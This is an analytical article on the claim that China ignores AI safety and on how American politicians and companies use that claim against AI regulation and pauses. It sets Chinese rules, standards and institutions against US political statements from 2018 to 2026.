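# Does China Ignore AI Safety? The Claim, Its Political Use and the Evidence

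## What the claim says and what "safety" means in it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, through research, engineering and law. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and people in both countries cite the other's conduct when they argue about domestic policy. American opponents of AI regulation often argue that China ignores AI safety, so American restraint would be pointless or would give China the lead.

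In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Brian Tse gives the claim in its everyday form: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, rejects the claim. He says its supporters reason that regulation would slow American developers while China would not slow its own, so racing ahead, even recklessly, is safer in the long run.

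Only the first half of that sentence is about China, and it is vague. "China" could mean the Communist Party leadership, a regulator, or a dozen competing companies. "Doesn't care" could refer to current law, officials' worries, engineers' work, or a guess about future behaviour. People who repeat the claim seldom specify which they mean, and people who deny it often respond to a different version.

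### Four versions of the claim

Three of the four versions of the claim below concern frontier safety, which is work to prevent catastrophic, rather than everyday, harm from frontier AI. The harm could come from misuse, when someone uses a model to prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

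| Version | What it asserts | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | China imposes few or no binding rules on AI | Rules that are only advice, or laws that nobody enforces | Legal duties on developers, and a regulator able to block a release or punish a breach |
| Official attention | Chinese authorities disregard catastrophic AI risk | Official silence on the subject, or speeches with no staff, money or duties behind them | Institutions, budgets or rules aimed at catastrophic risk |
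| Developer | Chinese AI companies do little frontier-safety work | No tests for dangerous capabilities; safeguards that fail at the first push | Tests, published results, and safeguards that hold up when outsiders check them |
| Reciprocity | China would keep going at full speed if the United States slowed down | Refusal of a fair and checkable offer of mutual limits | Acceptance of such limits, or a slowdown for China's own reasons |

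The regulation version of the claim is the easiest to test, because laws are public. It is harder to judge whether a rule is "binding", because a strict rule can be loosely enforced, and outsiders see the text of a rule before they see how it is enforced.

Official attention to safety is limited evidence of concern, because a government can make statements easily and can often set up institutions without much more effort. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judge that Beijing backs its new safety network mainly because it wants a seat in global discussions. If they are right, the network's existence is weak evidence of worry about catastrophe. But Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers seem to think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself beyond human control. A government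 that has considered a danger and judged it distant has not exactly ignored it, though the practical result may look much the same.

The version of the claim about developers is hard to check because companies can test a model without publishing the results. Published results therefore show only the minimum amount of safety work they have done.

Reciprocity is the hardest of the four to assess because it concerns how China would respond to a slowdown that has not happened. Statutes and test reports can't settle that, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as what Chinese leaders say they want, what they stand to gain or lose, and how they have behaved in comparable negotiations. The answer may also depend on the kind of slowdown, since China might ignore a unilateral American pause but accept a mutual one that both sides could verify.

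Official attention to AI safety does not show whether a government would reciprocate restraint. A government may fear catastrophe and still race because it fears its rival more. Shortages of chips or money, or a concern for public order, may also slow a government that has no such fear.

Some of the best-known political statements depend only on the reciprocity version. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). His statement could still be true even if Beijing had strict AI laws and its officials were deeply worried about rogue AI. Evidence about Chinese chatbot rules, which critics often cite in reply, therefore does little to refute it.

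The second half of Tse's sentence, "so why should we?", is a policy conclusion that doesn't follow from any of the four versions alone. It also depends on assumptions about the United States, such as how much a given rule would slow American companies or whether American models endanger Americans regardless of what China does. Someone could therefore favour or oppose regulation whether they accept all four versions or reject them all.

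### Frontier safety and content safety

Much of what Chinese officials call AI safety is content safety, which means keeping AI output within legal, political and social limits, including those of state censorship. The same institutions often work on both content safety and frontier safety. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese laboratories that test both whether a model's output would harm the country's national image (content safety) and whether the model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals (frontier safety).

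A national standard shows how much the two can differ. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services such as chatbots. It lists 31 safety risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and the promotion of terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as defamation and breach of privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

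The standard also calls for developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers use a separate set of at least 500 questions to check that the model refuses what it should, and another 500 to check that it does not refuse too much. The last set must include questions on China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that refused every question about politics would also fail.

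The list of 31 risks mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons. An examiner could perhaps fit a recipe for nerve gas under "endangering national security", or under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but the text does not require a test question about this, so a developer could apparently pass without one.

This test plainly counts as AI safety on the content reading, but it is close to irrelevant on the frontier reading. It is a demanding procedure, and its existence counts against the idea that China leaves chatbots alone. A small experiment in 2025 by Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, illustrates the difference between the two readings. He asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treats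 Uyghur cultural preservation as a matter of "undermining national unity". Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) replied with set phrases about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's model named some but also praised government initiatives.

Three models and one question can only illustrate the point. Still, the two evasive models did well by the standard the sample questions imply, and their answers don't show whether either would help a user culture a pathogen. Colville also argues that the filtering is itself a danger, because some lists of catastrophic risks include AI that lets an authoritarian government shape public opinion. In his view, the same test that a Chinese regulator would record as a safety measure is part of that danger.

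The two kinds of safety share tools. Developers can filter training data, attack their own models with hostile questions and teach them to refuse, whether the concern is political slogans or weapons recipes. A company that has built systems for content tests could adapt them for frontier tests at modest cost. The content rules do not show whether Chinese companies have done so.

### One word for safety and security

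Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security." The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against harm in general, as in "aviation safety," and "security" for protection against an adversary, as in "airport security."

As a result, the 2025 standard has two English titles. Its Chinese drafters called it "Basic security requirements". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety", reasoning that the text deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI, uses both words with a slash, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT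 2025)*.

So the phrase "AI *anquan*" in a Chinese document does not by itself prove much about the claim. It may refer to censorship, data protection, defence against hackers, prevention of catastrophe, or several of these at once. Western readers may think of runaway machines if it is translated as "safety" and of the police if it is translated as "security".

Specialists disagree over how far the meaning has shifted. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new roadmap for Chinese AI standards. Colville is more cautious, citing a pledge on AI *anquan* that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Singer saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville notes that 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed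 to the content standards, and infers that they probably meant "safety" in the Party's sense. The pledge's wording doesn't show which reading is right, and what the signatories went on to test would be better evidence.

### The bodies and companies involved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and AI services. Developers of public chatbots have to register their models with it before release.

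TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI safety standards and guidance under the CAC's direction. It prepared the standard that lists the 31 risks. Several companies that the standard governs helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests AI models. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a CAICT report observed that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has since extended its own benchmark to frontier risks.

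The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT and Tsinghua University. It represents China among the national AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself, at least in its first year, although some of its members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget.

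Nine developers matter most. Four are large internet companies with many other businesses: Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models; ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Tencent, owner of the messaging platform WeChat; and Baidu, known for its search engine. The other five are younger firms built around AI: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM), MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025, when its R1 model set off a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's market value that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes as the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history.

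R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and many of the leading Chinese models are too. This makes safeguards less effective, because a developer can monitor and restrict how people use a chatbot on its own servers but not how they use copies they run themselves.

### Two meanings of "ignores"

The claim that China ignores AI safety can mean that China does nothing, or almost nothing, about it. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the strict version, that China does nothing at all. The claim can also mean that China does less than the United States, and no amount of evidence from China alone can settle that comparison.

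NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* (2026) reports a Concordia AI finding that five of China's ten leading AI firms published results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. If the finding is sound, the claim that Chinese companies publish nothing on safety is false. Showing that they publish less than American companies would require the same count for American firms over the same period, using the same definition of a safety evaluation. Because "safety" is ambiguous, a count could also mix political tests with pathogen tests and make a country look diligent on frontier risk when it is not.

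The result can also depend on what is compared. One country might have more binding law and the other more published research, with no obvious way to weigh one against the other. AI Frontiers credits Chinese institutions with real advances in testing during 2025 but warns against taking these as evidence of a high absolute level of concern or action. The American baseline needs the same scrutiny, because a country could match the United States and still do too little if the United States does too little itself.

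Which meaning matters depends on the fear behind the argument. If the fear is that a disaster could begin with a Chinese model, the absolute level of Chinese safeguards matters, and the risk is no smaller because American safeguards are only slightly better. If the fear is that regulation will make American companies lose their lead, the relevant comparison is between the burdens the two governments place on their developers. Those burdens slow companies down whether they are meant to prevent a pandemic or to protect the Party's reputation.

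## How the claim is used against regulation and pauses

Opponents of AI regulation usually reduce their argument about China to a line in a speech or an advertisement and leave listeners to fill in the steps. Some of those steps have nothing to do with Chinese attitudes to safety, so this section sets them all out before covering who has used the argument and against what.

### The argument step by step

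Congress can order an American company to delay a model, but it cannot give DeepSeek the same order. If a law cost American developers six months and Chinese developers nothing, the Chinese would be six months closer to the front. The models that worried Congress would still appear, perhaps from a company beyond its reach. A supporter could put the full argument like this:

1. A binding rule or a pause would slow American frontier developers.
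2. American law would not bind developers in China, and China would not impose an equivalent limit on them.
3. Chinese developers would therefore close the gap or take the lead, and the United States might never win it back.
4. The country with the most capable AI gains military and economic power over others, and a large say in how the world uses the technology.
5. China would use that position with less care, or with less respect for freedom, than the United States would. The resulting harm would exceed whatever harm the rule or pause could prevent.

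Conclusion: the United States should not adopt the rule or the pause.

In this argument, China's attitude to safety may explain why it would not match an American limit, and may make a Chinese lead more dangerous. Neither point strictly requires China to neglect safety. Even a government that had strict rules and tested every model carefully could refuse to copy an American pause, or use AI to watch its citizens and put pressure on its neighbours. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rests on this concern about freedom. It argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

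The argument's strength also depends on the measure it is used against. A moratorium would slow American developers, while a requirement to publish test results might barely slow them. Politicians and companies have used the argument against both, often in the same words.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules greatly slow innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, rejects all three. He also finds the same reasoning in China, with the United States as the rival. If both governments accept it, each will refuse to slow down, as the other predicted.

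### From privacy law to AI safety bills

The argument is older than ChatGPT. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", who had different rules.

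Zuckerberg was also prepared to use the same argument against breaking up Facebook. A press photographer captured the notes he brought to Congress that week, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes their suggested reply to any such proposal, that it "strengthens Chinese companies". A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that Chinese technology companies "are not going to be broken up" and complained that they did not face the same scrutiny as Facebook.

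Sandberg's complaint is one of the few early statements that make a checkable claim about Chinese regulation, and part of it was soon out of date. The AI Now Institute points out that Chinese authorities went on to take tougher antitrust action against their own leading companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The institute also found that American lobbyists treated China as a "regulatory vacuum" on privacy while Beijing was building up its data protection law. Even so, in 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, opposed a federal privacy bill partly on the grounds that the United States was in "a global race with China to lead the world in AI".

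The target shifted to AI safety after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 his firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The site urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

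On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, connected the two events. He said R1 showed that the race was close and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was good evidence that the race was close, but it didn't show whether Biden's order had slowed any American company, and Sacks gave no example of a company it had slowed.

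Vice President JD Vance took the case to Europe in February, when he warned the Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and accused some authoritarian regimes of using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Abiri reports that the administration also pressed allies to deregulate. The European Commission's AI plan that April contained a milder version of the same worry. It aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and called for greater competitiveness, though wanting to compete does not depend on any view of Chinese safety practice.

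In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Its submission described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that every policy proposal referred to China, including those for faster data centre construction, wider government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Google's submission described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban did not become law. According to Abiri, its supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it.

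Campaign groups repeated the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and fight policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

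### The White House and Congress in 2026

By 2026 the race with China had become a standard justification in Congress for many policies connected with computing. *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky cited it when arguing for quicker broadband permits and again at a committee session on a bill to waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Another member, Andy Barr, used it to argue for more coal. In March Guthrie, House Speaker Mike Johnson and three other Republican leaders promised to act on a White House plan for AI legislation and "beat China in the global AI race" (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Four days later Johnson summed up his policy as "regulate only where we must" in a speech published by his office (Office of Speaker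 Johnson, 2026).

The argument's effect was clearest in May 2026, when Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary programme for developers to submit powerful new models for government testing 90 days before release. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days. The American lead can hardly have changed in a fortnight, so the argument seems to have affected the strength of the measure more than whether there would be one.

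The dispute intensified on September 12, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Trump responded within a day. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. He then called fears of catastrophe a "hoax" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

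Trump's position therefore rests mainly on a judgment about the danger. If the danger is a hoax, a rule would prevent little harm, and almost any risk of losing ground to China is reason enough to reject it.

Johnson's position is different because he accepts that there is a problem. He told CNN on September 13 that "China will overlap us". Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, took this as a warning about regulation in general, but the fuller account in ABC Color's *Líder del Congreso de EEUU rechaza freno a la IA* (2026) shows that Johnson was talking about a moratorium. He had no objection if companies chose to slow down, and he told NBC that there must be significant regulation to keep AI from getting out of control, provided it did not smother American innovation. Two days later he was less keen on government involvement, saying of the companies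 that "they can self-regulate", according to Dominican Republic Post's *US speaker rejects AI pause, warns of losing edge to China* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

Opposition to Johnson crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared together to demand limits on AI, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause development. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat working with Sanders on a bill, responded to the fear of losing ground to China. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports his view that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. At the same event, Guthrie dismissed the idea that the United States could limit itself and expect China to follow.

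The conservative commentator Scott Jennings made the bluntest statement that month, complaining that China "speeds ahead with zero regulation", as quoted in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). He added in a broadcast that the Chinese were "not gonna slow down on anything". But he also said that "responsible guardrails" might be acceptable.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI talks with China, made the argument most often, and his version of it changed. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June he called China getting ahead the country's biggest AI risk. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him saying in early September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". He told a House committee that it mattered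 "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that in the same testimony he accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. If he is right, Casar's point about a pause becomes stronger, because a pause would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

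In an October interview with Axios, Bessent proposed that the US and Chinese governments warn each other of AI emergencies (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). According to a Chinese-language account by 張, *貝森特：中國AI模型實力已達美國8至9成 擬建立兩國AI通報機制*, he also said that many Chinese models have 80 to 90 percent of the power of American ones and no safeguards, and that they can spread anywhere in the world. When the interviewer raised AI executives' fear of losing control of their models, Bessent replied that they should then slow down.

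Bessent kept to both themes after the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a November 10 speech in which he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, while continuing to compete. In a later CNBC interview, he said that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories ahead, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

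Unlike the numbered argument above, this one makes poor Chinese safeguards a direct reason for American speed. If unsafe models are already circulating, defenders need better ones. That is reasonable, but it supports giving defenders good tools more than it supports exempting developers from tests. Bessent's "any" is also wrong. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, among recent incidents with American systems.

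### How often the speakers allege neglect

Most of these statements are about who will be ahead in AI. The table separates each speaker's main point from anything they add about Chinese rules, safeguards or willingness to slow down.

| Speaker | Main point | Added about Chinese rules, safeguards or restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | American companies would fall behind | Chinese competitors have different rules |
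| Andreessen, 2023 | Chinese dominance is AI's greatest risk | Nothing |
| Website against SB 1047, 2024 | China would take the lead | Nothing |
| Sacks, 2025 | The race is close | Biden did not ask whether China would accept similar limits |
| Vance, 2025 | Regulation could kill the industry; authoritarian regimes misuse AI | Nothing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The Communist Party means to overtake the United States | Nothing |
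| American Edge Project, 2025 | China would surge ahead | Nothing |
| Leading the Future, 2025 | China could gain superiority | Nothing |
| Trump, May and September 2026 | The United States must keep its lead | Nothing |
| Johnson, September 2026 | China would overtake the United States during a moratorium | Nothing |
| Guthrie, September 2026 | The United States should not limit itself | China would not follow |
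| Jennings, September 2026 | Slowing down is foolish while China advances | China has no regulation and will not slow down |
| Bessent, June to September 2026 | Nothing matters more than staying ahead | Nothing |
| Bessent, October 2026 | Powerful Chinese models can spread anywhere | They have no safeguards |

Three of the fourteen entries contain an outright claim about Chinese rules, safeguards or restraint. Jennings asserts both the regulation and reciprocity versions, Guthrie only the reciprocity version, and Bessent the developer version. Zuckerberg and Sacks hint at lax Chinese rules. The subject does not come up in the other nine entries. The entries are prominent statements, not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the wider debate.

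No one in the table claims that Chinese authorities disregard catastrophic risk (the official-attention version). It would be hard for Bessent to claim this while planning to exchange testing methods with them.

A list of China's AI regulations is therefore a good answer to Jennings but a much weaker one to Johnson or Andreessen. Supporters of the argument make the opposite mistake if they move from "China will get ahead" to "China doesn't care about safety", because the second claim needs its own evidence.

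### Two more careful arguments about China

*Red Lines*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the national-security case in much more detail. It covers seven Chinese developers and sorts the risks from their models into three domains. The "kinetic" domain includes military uses, cyberattacks and possible help with biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage, and the "economic-technological" domain covers industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese systems. The models can harm Americans either because the Communist Party deliberately uses them or because cheap open-weight models spread abroad with their flaws and political slant intact.

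CNAS alleges that Chinese models have weak safeguards. It cites a US government evaluation in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. But it attributes the most serious risks to the political system in which the models are built, and better safety testing by developers would not remove those risks.

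CNAS also criticises the idea of an AI race. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States even if an American model is better, so CNAS wants the government to measure what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. It believes rankings make Washington complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. CNAS makes six recommendations, none of which is for Congress to spare American developers from regulation. They include official risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, a classified programme to attack and probe the models, and security alerts to the public.

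The reasoning could even support regulation in the United States. If a capability is dangerous regardless of who is ahead, an American model that has it should be tested too. CNAS would probably object, since it complains that Western researchers have inflated the risks of technology "built under the rule of law" while sparing Chinese developers from criticism. The rule of law makes a government less likely to use a model against its own citizens, but it offers less protection against a criminal who uses the model or a model that escapes its operators' control.

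Amodei accepts most of the numbered argument but draws a different conclusion from it. Kumari reports that he thinks American companies can slow down only within their lead over China. If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a serious danger to national security. With a hypothetical lead of nine months, American developers could spend some of that time on better safeguards and outside checks and still be ahead, but they could not spend twelve months.

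Months spent in this way can be regained only if the lead grows again, so Amodei combines pacing with tougher measures against China. He wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of trained models. He thinks these steps could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

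His plan has three stages. Companies would first admit independent evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and finally democratic and authoritarian governments would seek agreements. He expects the last stage to be difficult, because a country that secretly broke a general speed limit could gain enormously. An agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage. China's first response was cool. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst who described Beijing as "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had shaped.

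Neither Amodei's limit nor his plan depends on China neglecting AI safety. He needs a decent estimate of the American lead and some confidence that nothing else will erase it while American companies use it up. A stolen model or successful distillation could erase months of the lead even if American companies didn't slow down. But his argument leaves much more room for safety rules than Johnson's or Trump's does, because it allows a country to use its lead to slow down.

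### The race narrative and the people who gain from it

The Transformer investigation disputes the assumption, common among American politicians, that China is racing the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI applications through the economy. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer also found no concerted official effort to centralise computing power, a step it considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project.

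This is useful evidence about the state's priorities, but weaker evidence about the companies'. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all declared an interest in AGI, but replies that their companies invest far less than American ones: Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A shortage of money and chips could produce the same gap, even if the companies wanted AGI just as much. CNAS stresses that the same five-year plan lists AI first among frontier technologies. Both readings can be right, because a government can give AI the highest priority without aiming at AGI. China could also threaten American security, or overtake American companies in commercial uses, without seeking AGI.

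Transformer also warns that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling. When the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with an opening line about a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

Much of the investigation concerns financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and paid for campaigns against rules that would bind them. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Scale AI received a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022, and its founder, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and its chief executive says that America must own AI before China and Russia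 do. In 2021, twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. The AI Now Institute cites a Politico investigation that tied all twelve to organisations with links to the large technology companies or funding from them.

Companies also use the idea of a race to argue for whichever policy suits their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by exporting its technology, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that America wins by keeping chips from them. Each company would profit from the policy it recommends, so one cannot tell from the profit motive which of them is mistaken.

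The argument against regulation also depends on questions of fact, including whether a rule would slow American developers and whether China would match it. A venture capitalist's financial interest does not change the answers. Rejecting arguments because of their proponents' motives would disqualify the critics too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk that also funded research centres influential in Biden's chip policy. Even according to the investigation, some people who promote the race narrative sincerely believe it.

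A speaker's motives matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Legislators face a similar difficulty with safety rules. They can read Chinese law for themselves, but they depend largely on a model's developer to tell them how long a safety test would delay its release, and the developer has a reason to give a high figure.

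## The replies: China regulates more, or worries about other risks

Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he has often heard people in the AI industry say "I'm not a China expert, but" and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. People who study Chinese policy tend to give one of two replies. Some say the claim is false because China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Others say China takes AI risk seriously but ranks political control, social stability and cybersecurity ahead of runaway AI. The two replies are compatible, but they answer different versions of the claim, and the reply about rankings does less to weaken the case against a slowdown.

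### Heavier rules than America's

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published his reply the day after Trump signed the weakened testing order in June 2026. He argues that China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome" AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. He counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations, starting with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The most important, from 2023, requires developers to register and test generative models before the public can use them.

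Sheehan acknowledges that China's rules made some companies wait several months for permission to release a model and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial applications. But the Chinese requirements went far beyond anything in either version of Trump's order. He reasons that if Chinese developers could close most of the gap under those rules, American developers could keep their lead under much lighter ones.

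He concludes only that AI competition and regulation "are not incompatible". He says that regulation did not cause China to catch up and that Washington shouldn't just imitate Beijing. He attributes China's progress mainly to researchers and engineering resources, and thinks policy matters little compared with such fundamentals. But if policy matters so little, his example of China's success is weak evidence of how much its rules hinder AI development.

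Sheehan does admire the method, which Chinese officials describe as "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly and then revise them. Regulators who understood algorithms only crudely in 2022 learned about them through frequent meetings with companies. Sheehan sees the beginnings of an American equivalent in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also warns against rules that would load companies with paperwork without reducing risk.

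The weakest part of the argument is the claim that China has "largely caught up". Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, has consistently shown China nowhere near catching up in general capability. Sheehan grants that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. An opponent of regulation could therefore reply that the heavily regulated country is behind. Qian blames a shortage of advanced chips and memory, which has nothing to do with chatbot rules, but Sheehan's example still depends heavily on when one measures the gap.

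Tse made a case that went well beyond regulation in *Time* in August 2025. He reported that in April Xi Jinping had warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, of "unprecedented" risks from AI, and that the national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years combined, and the number of technical papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year.

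The 3,500 removals are good evidence that China enforces its rules, but not that it worries about frontier risk. The growth in papers is more relevant to that concern, though a field that doubles from a low base may still be small. The emergency plan is perhaps the strongest evidence, because governments write such plans for events they think could happen.

Tse concludes that the United States should take safety seriously too, and he regrets that the two governments had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024. However, his title, like the slogan he attacks, makes American policy depend on what China does.

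He also quotes Ding Xuexiang, a senior Chinese official, who told the Davos forum that a driver needs working brakes before accelerating with confidence. Tse takes this to mean that Chinese leaders see safety as a precondition for speed. But the remark is compatible with the reciprocity version of the claim, since it treats safety as a way to go faster and doesn't suggest any plan to slow down.

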